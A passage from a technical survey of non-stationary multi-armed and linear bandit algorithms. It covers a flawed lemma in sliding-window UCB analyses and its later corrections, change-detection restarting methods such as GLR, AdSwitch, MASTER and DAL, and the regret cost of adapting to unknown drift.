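Cheung and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better, by adapting the lower bound of Besbes and colleagues for separate arms. This lower bound doesn't use the lemma and still stands. With both an upper and a lower bound, the problem looked solved.

### An estimate outside the range of the past values

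The lemma holds when the actions are separate arms. Each coordinate of θ̂ is then an average of one arm's rewards in the window, shrunk slightly towards zero by the penalty. Apart from noise and shrinkage, it lies between the lowest and highest means the arm has had in the window, so it can't be further from the current mean than the mean has moved in that time.

This fails when actions are correlated. Suppose there is no noise and no penalty, and the parameter is (0.4, 0.2). The algorithm plays (1, 0) and receives 0.40. The first coordinate then drifts from 0.4 to 0.45, while the second stays at 0.2. The algorithm plays (1, 0.1) and receives 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47.

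Least squares finds the one parameter that fits both rewards exactly. The first reward sets the estimate's first coordinate to 0.40. The second reward is 0.07 higher, and the two actions differ only by 0.1 in the second position, so the estimate's second coordinate is 0.07/0.1 = 0.7. The true value was 0.2 throughout, so a drift of 0.05 in the parameter caused an error of 0.5 in the estimate.

In general, if the first coordinate drifts by d and the second action is (1, h), the estimate of the second coordinate is off by d/h. This error grows as h shrinks and the two actions become more alike.

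The penalty λ limits the effect but doesn't remove it. With λ = 1, the error in the second coordinate is 0.002 when each action is played once, but 0.42 when each is played 1,000 times, more than eight times the lemma's bound.

### The step that fails

The proof breaks the drift into single moves of the parameter and asks how far each one can shift the estimate. The answer depends on the matrix

M = V⁻¹A,

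where A is the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over the plays in the window that came before the move. The lemma needs M never to lengthen a vector.

Cheung and colleagues observed that M has the same eigenvalues as a certain symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. A symmetric matrix with such eigenvalues can't lengthen a vector. But M is generally not symmetric, even though V and A are, and the eigenvalues of a non-symmetric matrix don't limit how much it can lengthen a vector. In the example without the penalty, M has the rows (1, 0) and (−10, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, as the proof requires, yet it turns the drift (−0.05, 0) into a bias of (−0.05, 0.5).

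With separate arms, V and A are both diagonal, so M is too. Each diagonal entry of M is the share of an arm's plays that came before the move (slightly reduced by λ), so it is never more than 1.

Later papers repeated the error because the lemma was convenient. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu reused it in *Hedging the Drift* (2019), a longer version of their work. Russac and colleagues (2019) relied on it for a discounted algorithm, and Kim and Tewari (2020) relied on it for one that explores by adding random perturbations. The first version of a paper on restarts by Peng Zhao and co-authors also used it.

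Two groups then published the same correction independently. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, found the error while extending the discounted algorithm to reinforcement learning, though they credit Zhao with noticing it first. Their counterexample, which uses the actions (1, 0) and (1, 1), shows that the eigenvalue argument is invalid. But M doesn't lengthen any vector in that case, so the lemma itself could still have been true.

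Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rule that out in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, the corrected version of the restart paper. They construct a sequence of H rounds in which the first third use one action and the rest use another, almost parallel to it. M then lengthens some vector by a factor of at least 0.0564√H. The actual factor is 5.9 for 3,000 rounds and 18.5 for 30,000. If the parameter moved once, in the worst direction and just after the first third, the estimate would therefore shift 5.9 or 18.5 times as far.

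### A weaker rate without changing the algorithms

Both groups proved a correct version of the lemma, in which the bias is at most the path length inside the window times a factor proportional to √τ. Zhao and colleagues' example shows that any bound that holds for every sequence of actions must grow with √τ.

The regret bound then becomes τ^(3/2)P + T/√τ. The best window is shorter, about (T/P)^(1/2), and the rate is

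T^(3/4) P^(1/4).

If P is 1 and T is a million, ignoring constants, the recommended window shrinks from 10,000 rounds to 1,000 and the bound rises from 10,000 to about 32,000. The ratio between the two rates, (T/P)^(1/12), grows very slowly. The sliding-window, discounted and restarting algorithms all have the larger bound.

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) simplified the discounted algorithm and its proof. It reduced the exponent of the dimension in the bound from 7/8 to 3/4 but left the exponents of T and P unchanged.

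### Cases where the original rate holds

One way to recover T^(2/3) P^(1/3) is to assume that the actions are orthogonal, or perpendicular to one another. According to Touati and Vincent, Cheung and colleagues made this assumption in a revised version of their paper that acknowledges the mistake. The matrices V and A then share the same axes, M is symmetric and the lemma is true. But the assumption is restrictive, because playing an action reveals nothing about the actions perpendicular to it. The algorithm therefore no longer benefits from the shared parameter, which was the reason to use a linear model.

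A second way uses a linear bandit algorithm designed for adversarial rewards and restarts it at regular intervals. Cheung and colleagues describe it in the 2022 journal version of *Hedging the Drift*. It needs no condition on the directions but requires the same set of actions in every round. It avoids least squares and, as with Rexp3, works because one action stays close to the best throughout each block between restarts. The restart schedule depends on P, though Wei and Luo (2021) reach the rate for fixed action sets without knowing P.

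The Rexp3 argument fails when the available actions change, because no single action is then a useful benchmark. For example, a news site may have a different set of stories for each visitor, so the best choice can differ in every round even if θ stays fixed.

### Is the original rate false for window-based UCB?

Nobody has proved or refuted the rate for changing action sets. Refuting the lemma removes the proof of the rate, but proving that the algorithm does worse would require a problem on which its regret exceeds that rate. Touati and Vincent write in their conclusion that forgetting strategies were mistakenly believed to be optimal, but this goes further than their result, and they call the question open earlier in the paper. Zhao and colleagues say they are not sure whether the analysis or the algorithm is responsible for the gap.

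The algorithm may do better than its bound, because the bias is large only in directions that the window has barely explored, and the bonus is large there too. In the example with 1,000 plays of each action and λ = 1, the estimate for the action (0, 1) is too high by 0.42, and the width of that action is 0.41. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a 1% error probability, β is about 3.4, so the bonus is about 1.4, which easily covers the bias.

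This holds more generally. Suppose every action has a length of at most 1 and the parameter moves by at most D within any window. The drift then changes each reward in the window by at most D, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the bias in any action's estimated reward to

√τ × D × width.

If the drift is spread evenly over the horizon, D is about τP/T. With τ = (T/P)^(2/3), √τ × D is then about 1, so raising β by about 1 is enough to cover the bias. The regret is still of order T^(2/3) P^(1/3).

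Drift that comes in bursts makes β hard to choose. A window that contains a burst has a much larger D than average. A β large enough for that window would make the algorithm explore far too much in all the others, and the timing of the bursts is unknown.

Simulations are unlikely to settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues ran one for 50,000 rounds with a parameter that moved steadily around half a circle, so P was about 3.1. For these values the two rates differ by a factor of only 2.2, which unknown constants could easily hide. They also used a window of 1,500 rounds, which is ten times the length their theory gives and longer than the roughly 1,000 rounds the original rate would give.

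### Treating drift as an error in the model

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, prove the T^(2/3) P^(1/3) rate for action sets that change from round to round, provided that P is known. Their algorithm restarts at regular intervals, and the proof treats each block as a problem with a fixed parameter and a slightly wrong model:

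1. Take the parameter in the block's first round as the fixed one. If actions have a length of at most 1, every action's true mean stays within ε of what this parameter predicts, where ε is the path length inside the block.
2. Algorithms already exist for linear bandits whose model is wrong by up to ε. Over n rounds, their regret is of order √n + nε, measured against the best available action in each round.
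3. Add this up over blocks of n rounds. The first term gives T/√n and the second gives nP.
4. A block length of (T/P)^(2/3) balances the two and gives T^(2/3) P^(1/3).

The second step is the important one, because the model error enters the regret as nε, without the extra factor of √n that the corrected lemma would add. To achieve this, the algorithm has to adapt to ε, which it doesn't know for any particular block even if it knows the total P. Hu and colleagues therefore run several learners side by side, tuned to guesses at ε that double from one learner to the next. A master algorithm learns which of them collects the most reward. It can then use different learners for blocks with a burst of drift and for quiet blocks, which a single fixed β does not allow.

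This version covers action sets that depend on the algorithm's earlier choices, such as when an advertiser limits how often the same person sees an advert, but the parameter's path must still be fixed in advance.

Their second result does use upper confidence bounds. When each round has finitely many actions, and the action sets and parameters are all fixed in advance, restarting an existing algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves the same powers of T and P without a master algorithm or a guess at ε. SupLinUCB sorts its rounds into stages and estimates the parameter separately in each, which keeps the rewards within a stage independent. Optimism can therefore achieve the original rate, at least in this more elaborate form.

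For general action sets, Hu and colleagues' bound still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about the sixth root of the dimension. They also leave open whether a single learner could adapt to the unknown drift in each block without the master algorithm.

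## Detecting changes when their number is unknown

The right window, discount factor or restart length depends on how much the rewards change, which someone running a website rarely knows in advance. An algorithm can try to learn the right setting as it plays, or keep all its data until it detects a change in the rewards.

### Learning the window during play

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu proposed the first approach, *bandit-over-bandit*, in *Hedging the Drift*. It divides the horizon into blocks of H rounds and restarts sliding-window UCB in each block. A second algorithm, Exp3, picks each block's window length from a short list, treating each length as an arm and the block's total reward as the payoff.

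The block length causes the trouble:

1. There are T/H blocks, and a block's total reward can be anything from 0 to H. Exp3's regret for learning which window is best is therefore of order H√(T/H), or √(TH).
2. No block keeps data from an earlier one, so the algorithm relearns the arms every H rounds. With K arms, that adds regret of order T√(K/H).
3. The two are equal when H is about √(KT), and both are then of order K^(1/4) T^(3/4).

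With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the T^(3/4) term is about 1,200 before constants and logarithms, more than UCB1's 660 in JUMP. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, give the same term when EXP3.S replaces sliding-window UCB. The term is present even if nothing changes. It exceeds the best rate for gradual drift, V^(1/3) T^(2/3), unless V is above about T^(1/4).

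### Restarting on an alarm

The second approach adds a *change detector*, a rule that raises an alarm when an arm's recent rewards look different from its earlier ones. Hartland and colleagues combined a detector with UCB in an algorithm called Adapt-EVE, and several others followed. Most needed to know the number of changes or their size. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, give a general recipe that needs neither:

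1. Choose a stationary algorithm, such as UCB1, and a fraction α of rounds for forced exploration.
2. Once every K/α rounds, play each of the K arms once, whatever the stationary algorithm would do. These plays matter because UCB1 tries a neglected arm too rarely to notice that it has improved.
3. In all other rounds, let the stationary algorithm choose. It learns only from its own plays, so its usual regret bound still applies.
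4. Give every reward, forced or not, to the detector for that arm.
5. If any detector raises an alarm, discard all data from all arms and start again.

One suitable detector is the *generalised likelihood ratio* test. It cuts an arm's n rewards into the first s and the remaining n − s, and takes the difference d between the two averages. For rewards between 0 and 1, a common form of the test computes

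2d² × s(n − s)/n

for every possible cut, and raises an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold. The threshold grows with ln n and with the logarithm of the inverse false-alarm probability.

In JUMP, UCB1 has about 4,750 rewards from arm A when its mean falls by 0.4. Each new reward adds about 0.32 to the statistic. The threshold, ln(n^1.5/0.01), is about 17 here, so the alarm comes after about 55 plays at the new mean.

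The next table again leaves out noise, so it includes no false alarms. The forced share is √(kK ln T/T), where k is one more than the number of alarms so far. The share starts at about 4%, or one play of each arm every 47 rounds.

| | Regret if A stays at 0.7 | Regret in JUMP |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 62 | 660 |
| Sliding window of 2,000 | 180 | 270 |
| UCB1 with detector and forced plays | 105 | 160 |

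The last algorithm does not require the number of changes as an input. But most of its speed in JUMP comes from using the rewards of UCB1's own plays. If the detector used only forced plays, it would have 106 old rewards from A and would need about 60 new ones, which would take 2,800 rounds to collect.

The threshold that Huang and colleagues use in their proof is much higher. For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, it is about 83 if the detector uses all rewards and 69 if it uses only those from forced plays. With all rewards, the detector takes about 270 plays to raise an alarm. With forced plays only, it never raises one, because the statistic cannot exceed 2d²s when there are s rewards from before the change, and this limit is 34 for 106 rewards. A detector therefore needs enough data from before a change as well as after it.

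### Exploration, delay and false alarms

The right amount of forced exploration depends on three sources of regret. Suppose there are N changes, each shifting some arm's mean by at least a fixed amount, and the regret in any round is at most 1.

Forced plays lose at most αT. After a change, the detector needs a number of new rewards proportional to ln T, and it gets one from each arm every K/α rounds. The delays after the N changes therefore add regret of order NK ln T/α. A false alarm wastes good data, but the detection threshold depends only on the logarithm of the false alarm probability, so reducing that probability below 1/T lengthens the delay by only a constant factor and makes the expected loss from false alarms negligible.

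Regret from exploration rises with α and regret from delay falls with it. They are equal when

α = √(NK ln T / T),

and the total is then of order √(NKT ln T). Since N is unknown, Huang and colleagues replace it with k, the number of alarms so far plus one. The early delays are then longer than they would be with N known, but the sum of 1/√k over N changes is at most 2√N, so the total delay at most doubles.

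The resulting regret is within a factor of √(ln T) of the best possible when the number of changes is known. The theorem applies when the noise level is known and changes are at least about √(T ln T) rounds apart, which is about 300 rounds for T = 10,000, ignoring constants. If two changes come too close together, the detector may miss one and then have a mix of data from before and after it when the next arrives. Huang and colleagues expect their algorithm to recover after a few missed changes, and it did so in simulations, but they have not proved it.

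### Checking for changes of every size

AdSwitch achieved the same rate earlier, without requiring changes to be large or far apart. Auer, Gajane and Ortner introduced it for two arms in 2018 and extended it to any number of arms in 2019. In each episode, the algorithm discards arms that look clearly worse but rechecks them occasionally, and it starts a new episode when it finds a change.

The difficulty is that a small change takes many plays to detect. Confirming a change of size ε takes about 1/ε² plays, leaving out logarithms. AdSwitch makes checks for small changes long but rare:

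1. In each round, it starts a check for a change of size ε on a discarded arm with a probability of about ε√(ℓ/(KT)), where ℓ is the number of episodes so far.
2. It runs such checks only if the arm's gap is at most a constant times ε. A check then loses about ε in each of 1/ε² rounds, or 1/ε in total.
3. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of √(ℓ/(KT)) per arm and round, whatever ε is. Over K arms and T rounds that is √(ℓKT).
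4. If a discarded arm improves enough to beat the others by ε, the wait for a suitable check is about √(KT/ℓ)/ε rounds. Each of them loses ε, so the loss is √(KT/ℓ), again whatever ε is.

Summed over L episodes, the last loss is at most 2√(KLT), so the total regret has the best possible order. However, Huang and colleagues report that the algorithm requires far more computation than a simple detector and that, in earlier experiments, it did worse than algorithms designed for fixed means.

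### Counting only the changes that matter

Restarting after every change can be wasteful. Suppose arm A has a mean of 0.7 throughout and arm B's mean switches between 0.5 and 0.6 every ten rounds. A is always the best arm, but over 10,000 rounds there are about 1,000 changes, so √(KLT) is about 4,500.

In 2022, Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe addressed an unknown number of changes by counting only *significant shifts*. An arm has significant regret if, over some interval of n rounds, its gaps to the best arm in each round add up to at least √(Kn), where K is the number of arms. A significant shift happens once every arm has had significant regret since the last shift. Until then, at least one arm has remained safe to play, so no restart is needed.

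The example with the switching arm has no significant shifts. JUMP has one, 50 rounds after A falls, when A's regret reaches 50 × 0.2 = √(2 × 50) = 10. B already had significant regret early in the first half. DRIFT has 9,999 breakpoints but also only one significant shift, about 1,600 rounds after the means cross.

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm has regret of order √(KST), up to logarithmic factors, where S is one more than the number of significant shifts. It doesn't need S as an input. It eliminates arms as they accumulate regret, and at random times it runs a *replay* that temporarily brings back eliminated arms. It restarts only when no arm is left. The same bound gives the best rate for a variation budget, since a mean that moves little cannot cause many significant shifts. Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, similarly use replays and elimination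 when the arms form a continuous range, such as possible prices.

### MASTER: one wrapper for many problems

AdSwitch applies only to ordinary bandits. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed MASTER, which adds change detection to almost any UCB-type algorithm. Ignoring logarithms and other factors, they give its regret as the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stationary segments and V is the variation. MASTER does not need L or V as inputs.

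MASTER runs copies of the base algorithm for different lengths of time. In a block of 8,192 rounds, one copy covers the whole block. MASTER also cuts the block into pieces of 4,096 rounds, 2,048 rounds and so on, and starts a copy on each piece with probability roughly equal to the square root of the piece's share of the block. For 128-round pieces the probability is 1/8, so about 8 of the 64 pieces get a copy. In each round the shortest current copy chooses the arm and learns from the reward, and the others pause. Short copies start from scratch and so explore all the arms, which can reveal large changes quickly, while longer copies can find small changes.

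MASTER runs two tests of whether its results are consistent with fixed means, rather than comparing old and new rewards from an arm. If the means are fixed, the index that UCB uses to choose an arm is nearly always above the best mean. The first test restarts MASTER if a copy of the base algorithm has an average reward well above the lowest such index in the block, which suggests that some arm has improved. The second restarts it if the rewards have been so far below the indices that the regret exceeds the base algorithm's bound.

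### Tests that never trigger

The thresholds in these tests are very high. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, work out when MASTER could ever pass them. Rewards and indices lie between 0 and 1, so neither test's statistic can exceed 1. The threshold of the first test is at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T.

At 10,000 rounds that is about 71. It falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds, which they give as the minimum horizon for detection. With the settings Wei and Luo suggest for two arms, the minimum is 143 billion. The second test has 18 in place of 54, so by the same arithmetic it can first detect a change at about 80 million rounds, still far more than most uses involve.

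The regret bound has the same problem. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that with all its constants it is at least

24 (log₂ T + 1) ln T √T (1 + 15 ln T).

Regret can never exceed T, but this bound stays above T until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, so it is uninformative before then. At 10,000 rounds, it is about 44 million.

They also ran MASTER 4,000 times per setting on five-armed problems with horizons of up to 100,000 rounds. It declared no changes in any setting they report, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarts at random in 5% of rounds. An earlier detection algorithm, GLR-klUCB, declared 8.3 changes on average when there were ten of moderate size, and 1.2 when the ten were very small.

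Versions of the detection algorithm without forced plays did better than GLR-klUCB, and better than a restarting algorithm that was given the frequency of reward changes, which complicates the case for forced exploration. The rewards in these problems changed many times within 100,000 rounds, and each restart makes UCB explore all the arms again, which may have been enough exploration. The theory requires forced plays to guard against the worst case.

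### A disputed step in MASTER's proof

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (April 2026) raise a more basic objection, that MASTER's regret proof contains an error. One lemma uses the probability that a copy starts in round t, given that no test has yet ended the block. The proof takes this to be the original probability of the coin toss. They argue that the copies influence when the block ends, so the condition changes the probability. They doubt that the proof can be easily repaired. The objection also affects Wei and Luo's rate for linear bandits with an unknown path length, which relies on the same proof.

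This part of the proof may be sound, though. Whether a block is still running at the start of round t depends only on copies that started earlier. The coin toss that decides whether a copy starts in round t is independent of those earlier copies, so its probability given the past is unchanged. The lemma also involves a condition on the index in round t, which does depend on the toss, so the argument would need some care there. Even if the bound holds, its constants are too large for it to be informative at practical horizons.

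The critics of MASTER belong to the University of Illinois group that develops competing detection procedures. But their threshold calculation is simple enough to check by hand and doesn't depend on their experiments.

### The October 2026 extension

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to nine types of bandit problem. With many or infinitely many actions, forced plays of every action would take too many rounds, so the paper's algorithm, DAL, forces plays of only a small set, chosen so that any relevant change affects at least one action in it. In a linear bandit with d coordinates, d linearly independent actions are enough, because a change in the hidden parameter must alter the mean reward of at least one of them.

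The theorem again assumes that changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. If the stationary algorithm has regret of order C√T, then with N changes DAL has regret of order C√((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. For linear bandits this rate is d√(NT), which matches the best earlier result. For generalised linear bandits, in which the mean reward is a curved function of x·θ, DAL improves on an earlier rate of order N^(1/3) T^(2/3).

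In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 15 runs per setting, rewards changed about 9, 76 or 660 times on average, and the changes could be arbitrarily close together. DAL outperformed its competitors, including some that were told the amount of change. Its advantage was largest when stable periods were long and smaller when changes were frequent, because it missed more of them. On nine benchmarks built from real data, such as news clicks and stock prices, it performed best or nearly best.

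However, the experiments provide little evidence about forced exploration. DAL's formula for the share of forced rounds divides by ln² T, which makes the share tiny at this horizon. With ten probe actions and 50,000 rounds, forced cycles are initially more than 160,000 rounds apart, so after one pass through the probes, DAL does no more forced exploration until a restart. In the tests with finitely many actions, the detectors also used the rewards from the algorithm's own plays, and must have relied mostly on those.

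In a separate experiment, DAL used only forced plays to detect changes. Over 50,000 rounds, it detected 5.1 of 9.3 changes on average, after a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues then used a small bandit algorithm to choose which action to probe, favouring those with the strongest signs of change. This raised the number detected to 6.3 and cut the delay to 1,030 rounds, but regret stayed almost the same. Over a million rounds, the delay fell from 7,482 to 3,288 rounds and regret fell by 13%.

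### When a detector built for jumps copes with drift

Gradual drift has no single moment of change to detect. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on three kinds of linear and generalised linear bandit whose hidden parameter takes a small random step each round. They compared it with WeightUCB, a discounted algorithm that was given the true amount of variation.

DAL did better when the steps were small. At the smallest step size, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one generalised linear setting and 3.4 times in the other. WeightUCB overtook DAL once the step size exceeded about 0.1 in linear bandits and about 1 in one generalised linear setting. In the other generalised linear setting, WeightUCB stayed 3–4% behind.

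They explain that a small step is hard to distinguish from noise over a short period, so the environment looks stationary to the learner. Once enough small steps add up, the detector raises an alarm and the algorithm restarts. If the steps are large, the old estimates become wrong before the detector has enough evidence. They offer this to explain the results and leave a regret bound for drift to future work.

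Suppose an algorithm plays A in every round of DRIFT, again without noise. After n rounds, the later half of its rewards averages 0.00002n below the earlier half, so the statistic is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × n³. It passes the practical threshold at around round 4,400, when A's mean reward is still about 0.02 above B's. The algorithm therefore discards its old rewards shortly before the means cross.

If the same drift takes T rounds, the statistic is 0.02n³/T², and the number of rounds before the first alarm is proportional to T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The restart length of Besbes and colleagues grows at the same rate when V is fixed, but the detector does not need V as an input. The calculation assumes a steady trend in an arm that the algorithm keeps playing. Slow improvement in an arm it rarely plays would take much longer to detect.

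### What adapting costs

Algorithms such as AdSwitch match the best regret rate for a known number of changes without being told that number. But that rate is of order √T even when nothing changes, so an algorithm that is prepared for changes gives up the logarithmic regret UCB1 achieves when rewards don't drift.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* measures the cost of adapting. It first finds the best possible regret when the user supplies both V and Q, an upper limit on the sum over rounds of the largest reward variance. Within a logarithmic factor, it is the smaller of T and

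K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) × min(V, √V).

The first term is for trying each arm, the second for estimating fixed means from noisy rewards, and the third for estimating changing ones. The last term doesn't contain Q, so it remains even if the rewards have no noise. One play then reveals an arm's current mean exactly, but the algorithm must still keep checking the arms it isn't playing.

To find the price of not knowing V, the paper considers noise-free problems in which one arm may improve once, with a known gap g. Suppose an algorithm may have regret of at most r when nothing changes. With two arms, its worst-case regret when the arm does improve is then of order

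g√T + g²T/(r + g),

or gT if that is smaller. With g = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,700 for r = 1, 290 for r = 10 and 100 for r = 50.

An algorithm that knows the rewards won't change can try each arm once and has constant regret. One that knows V can keep its regret to order √T if there is a change. An algorithm that knows neither and incurs regret r from checks does worse than the first by a factor of about r, and worse than the second by a factor of about √T/r. These factors are equal when r is T^(1/4), so it must do worse by at least that factor in one of the two cases. For K arms the factor is of order (T/K)^(1/4), or about 8 with two arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. How best to schedule checks when the noise is low but neither budget is known remains open.

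Qian and Wei avoid part of a similar loss. They ask whether one algorithm can have both static regret of order √(KT) and dynamic regret of order √(KLT). A single exploration rate seems unable to do this, since low static regret requires a rate of about 1/√T and low dynamic regret requires one of about √(L/T). But if extra exploration finds an arm that has improved, the algorithm can earn more than the best fixed arm for a while, which offsets the regret from exploring. If no neglected arm improves, exploring less does no harm.

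Their algorithm switches between more and less exploration as it learns which yields more reward. It achieves both rates when the rewards have no noise, L is known and the changes are fixed in advance. If an opponent can reverse an improvement as soon as the algorithm finds it, the extra reward disappears. Qian and Wei prove that no algorithm can then achieve both rates, even with noise-free rewards and known L.
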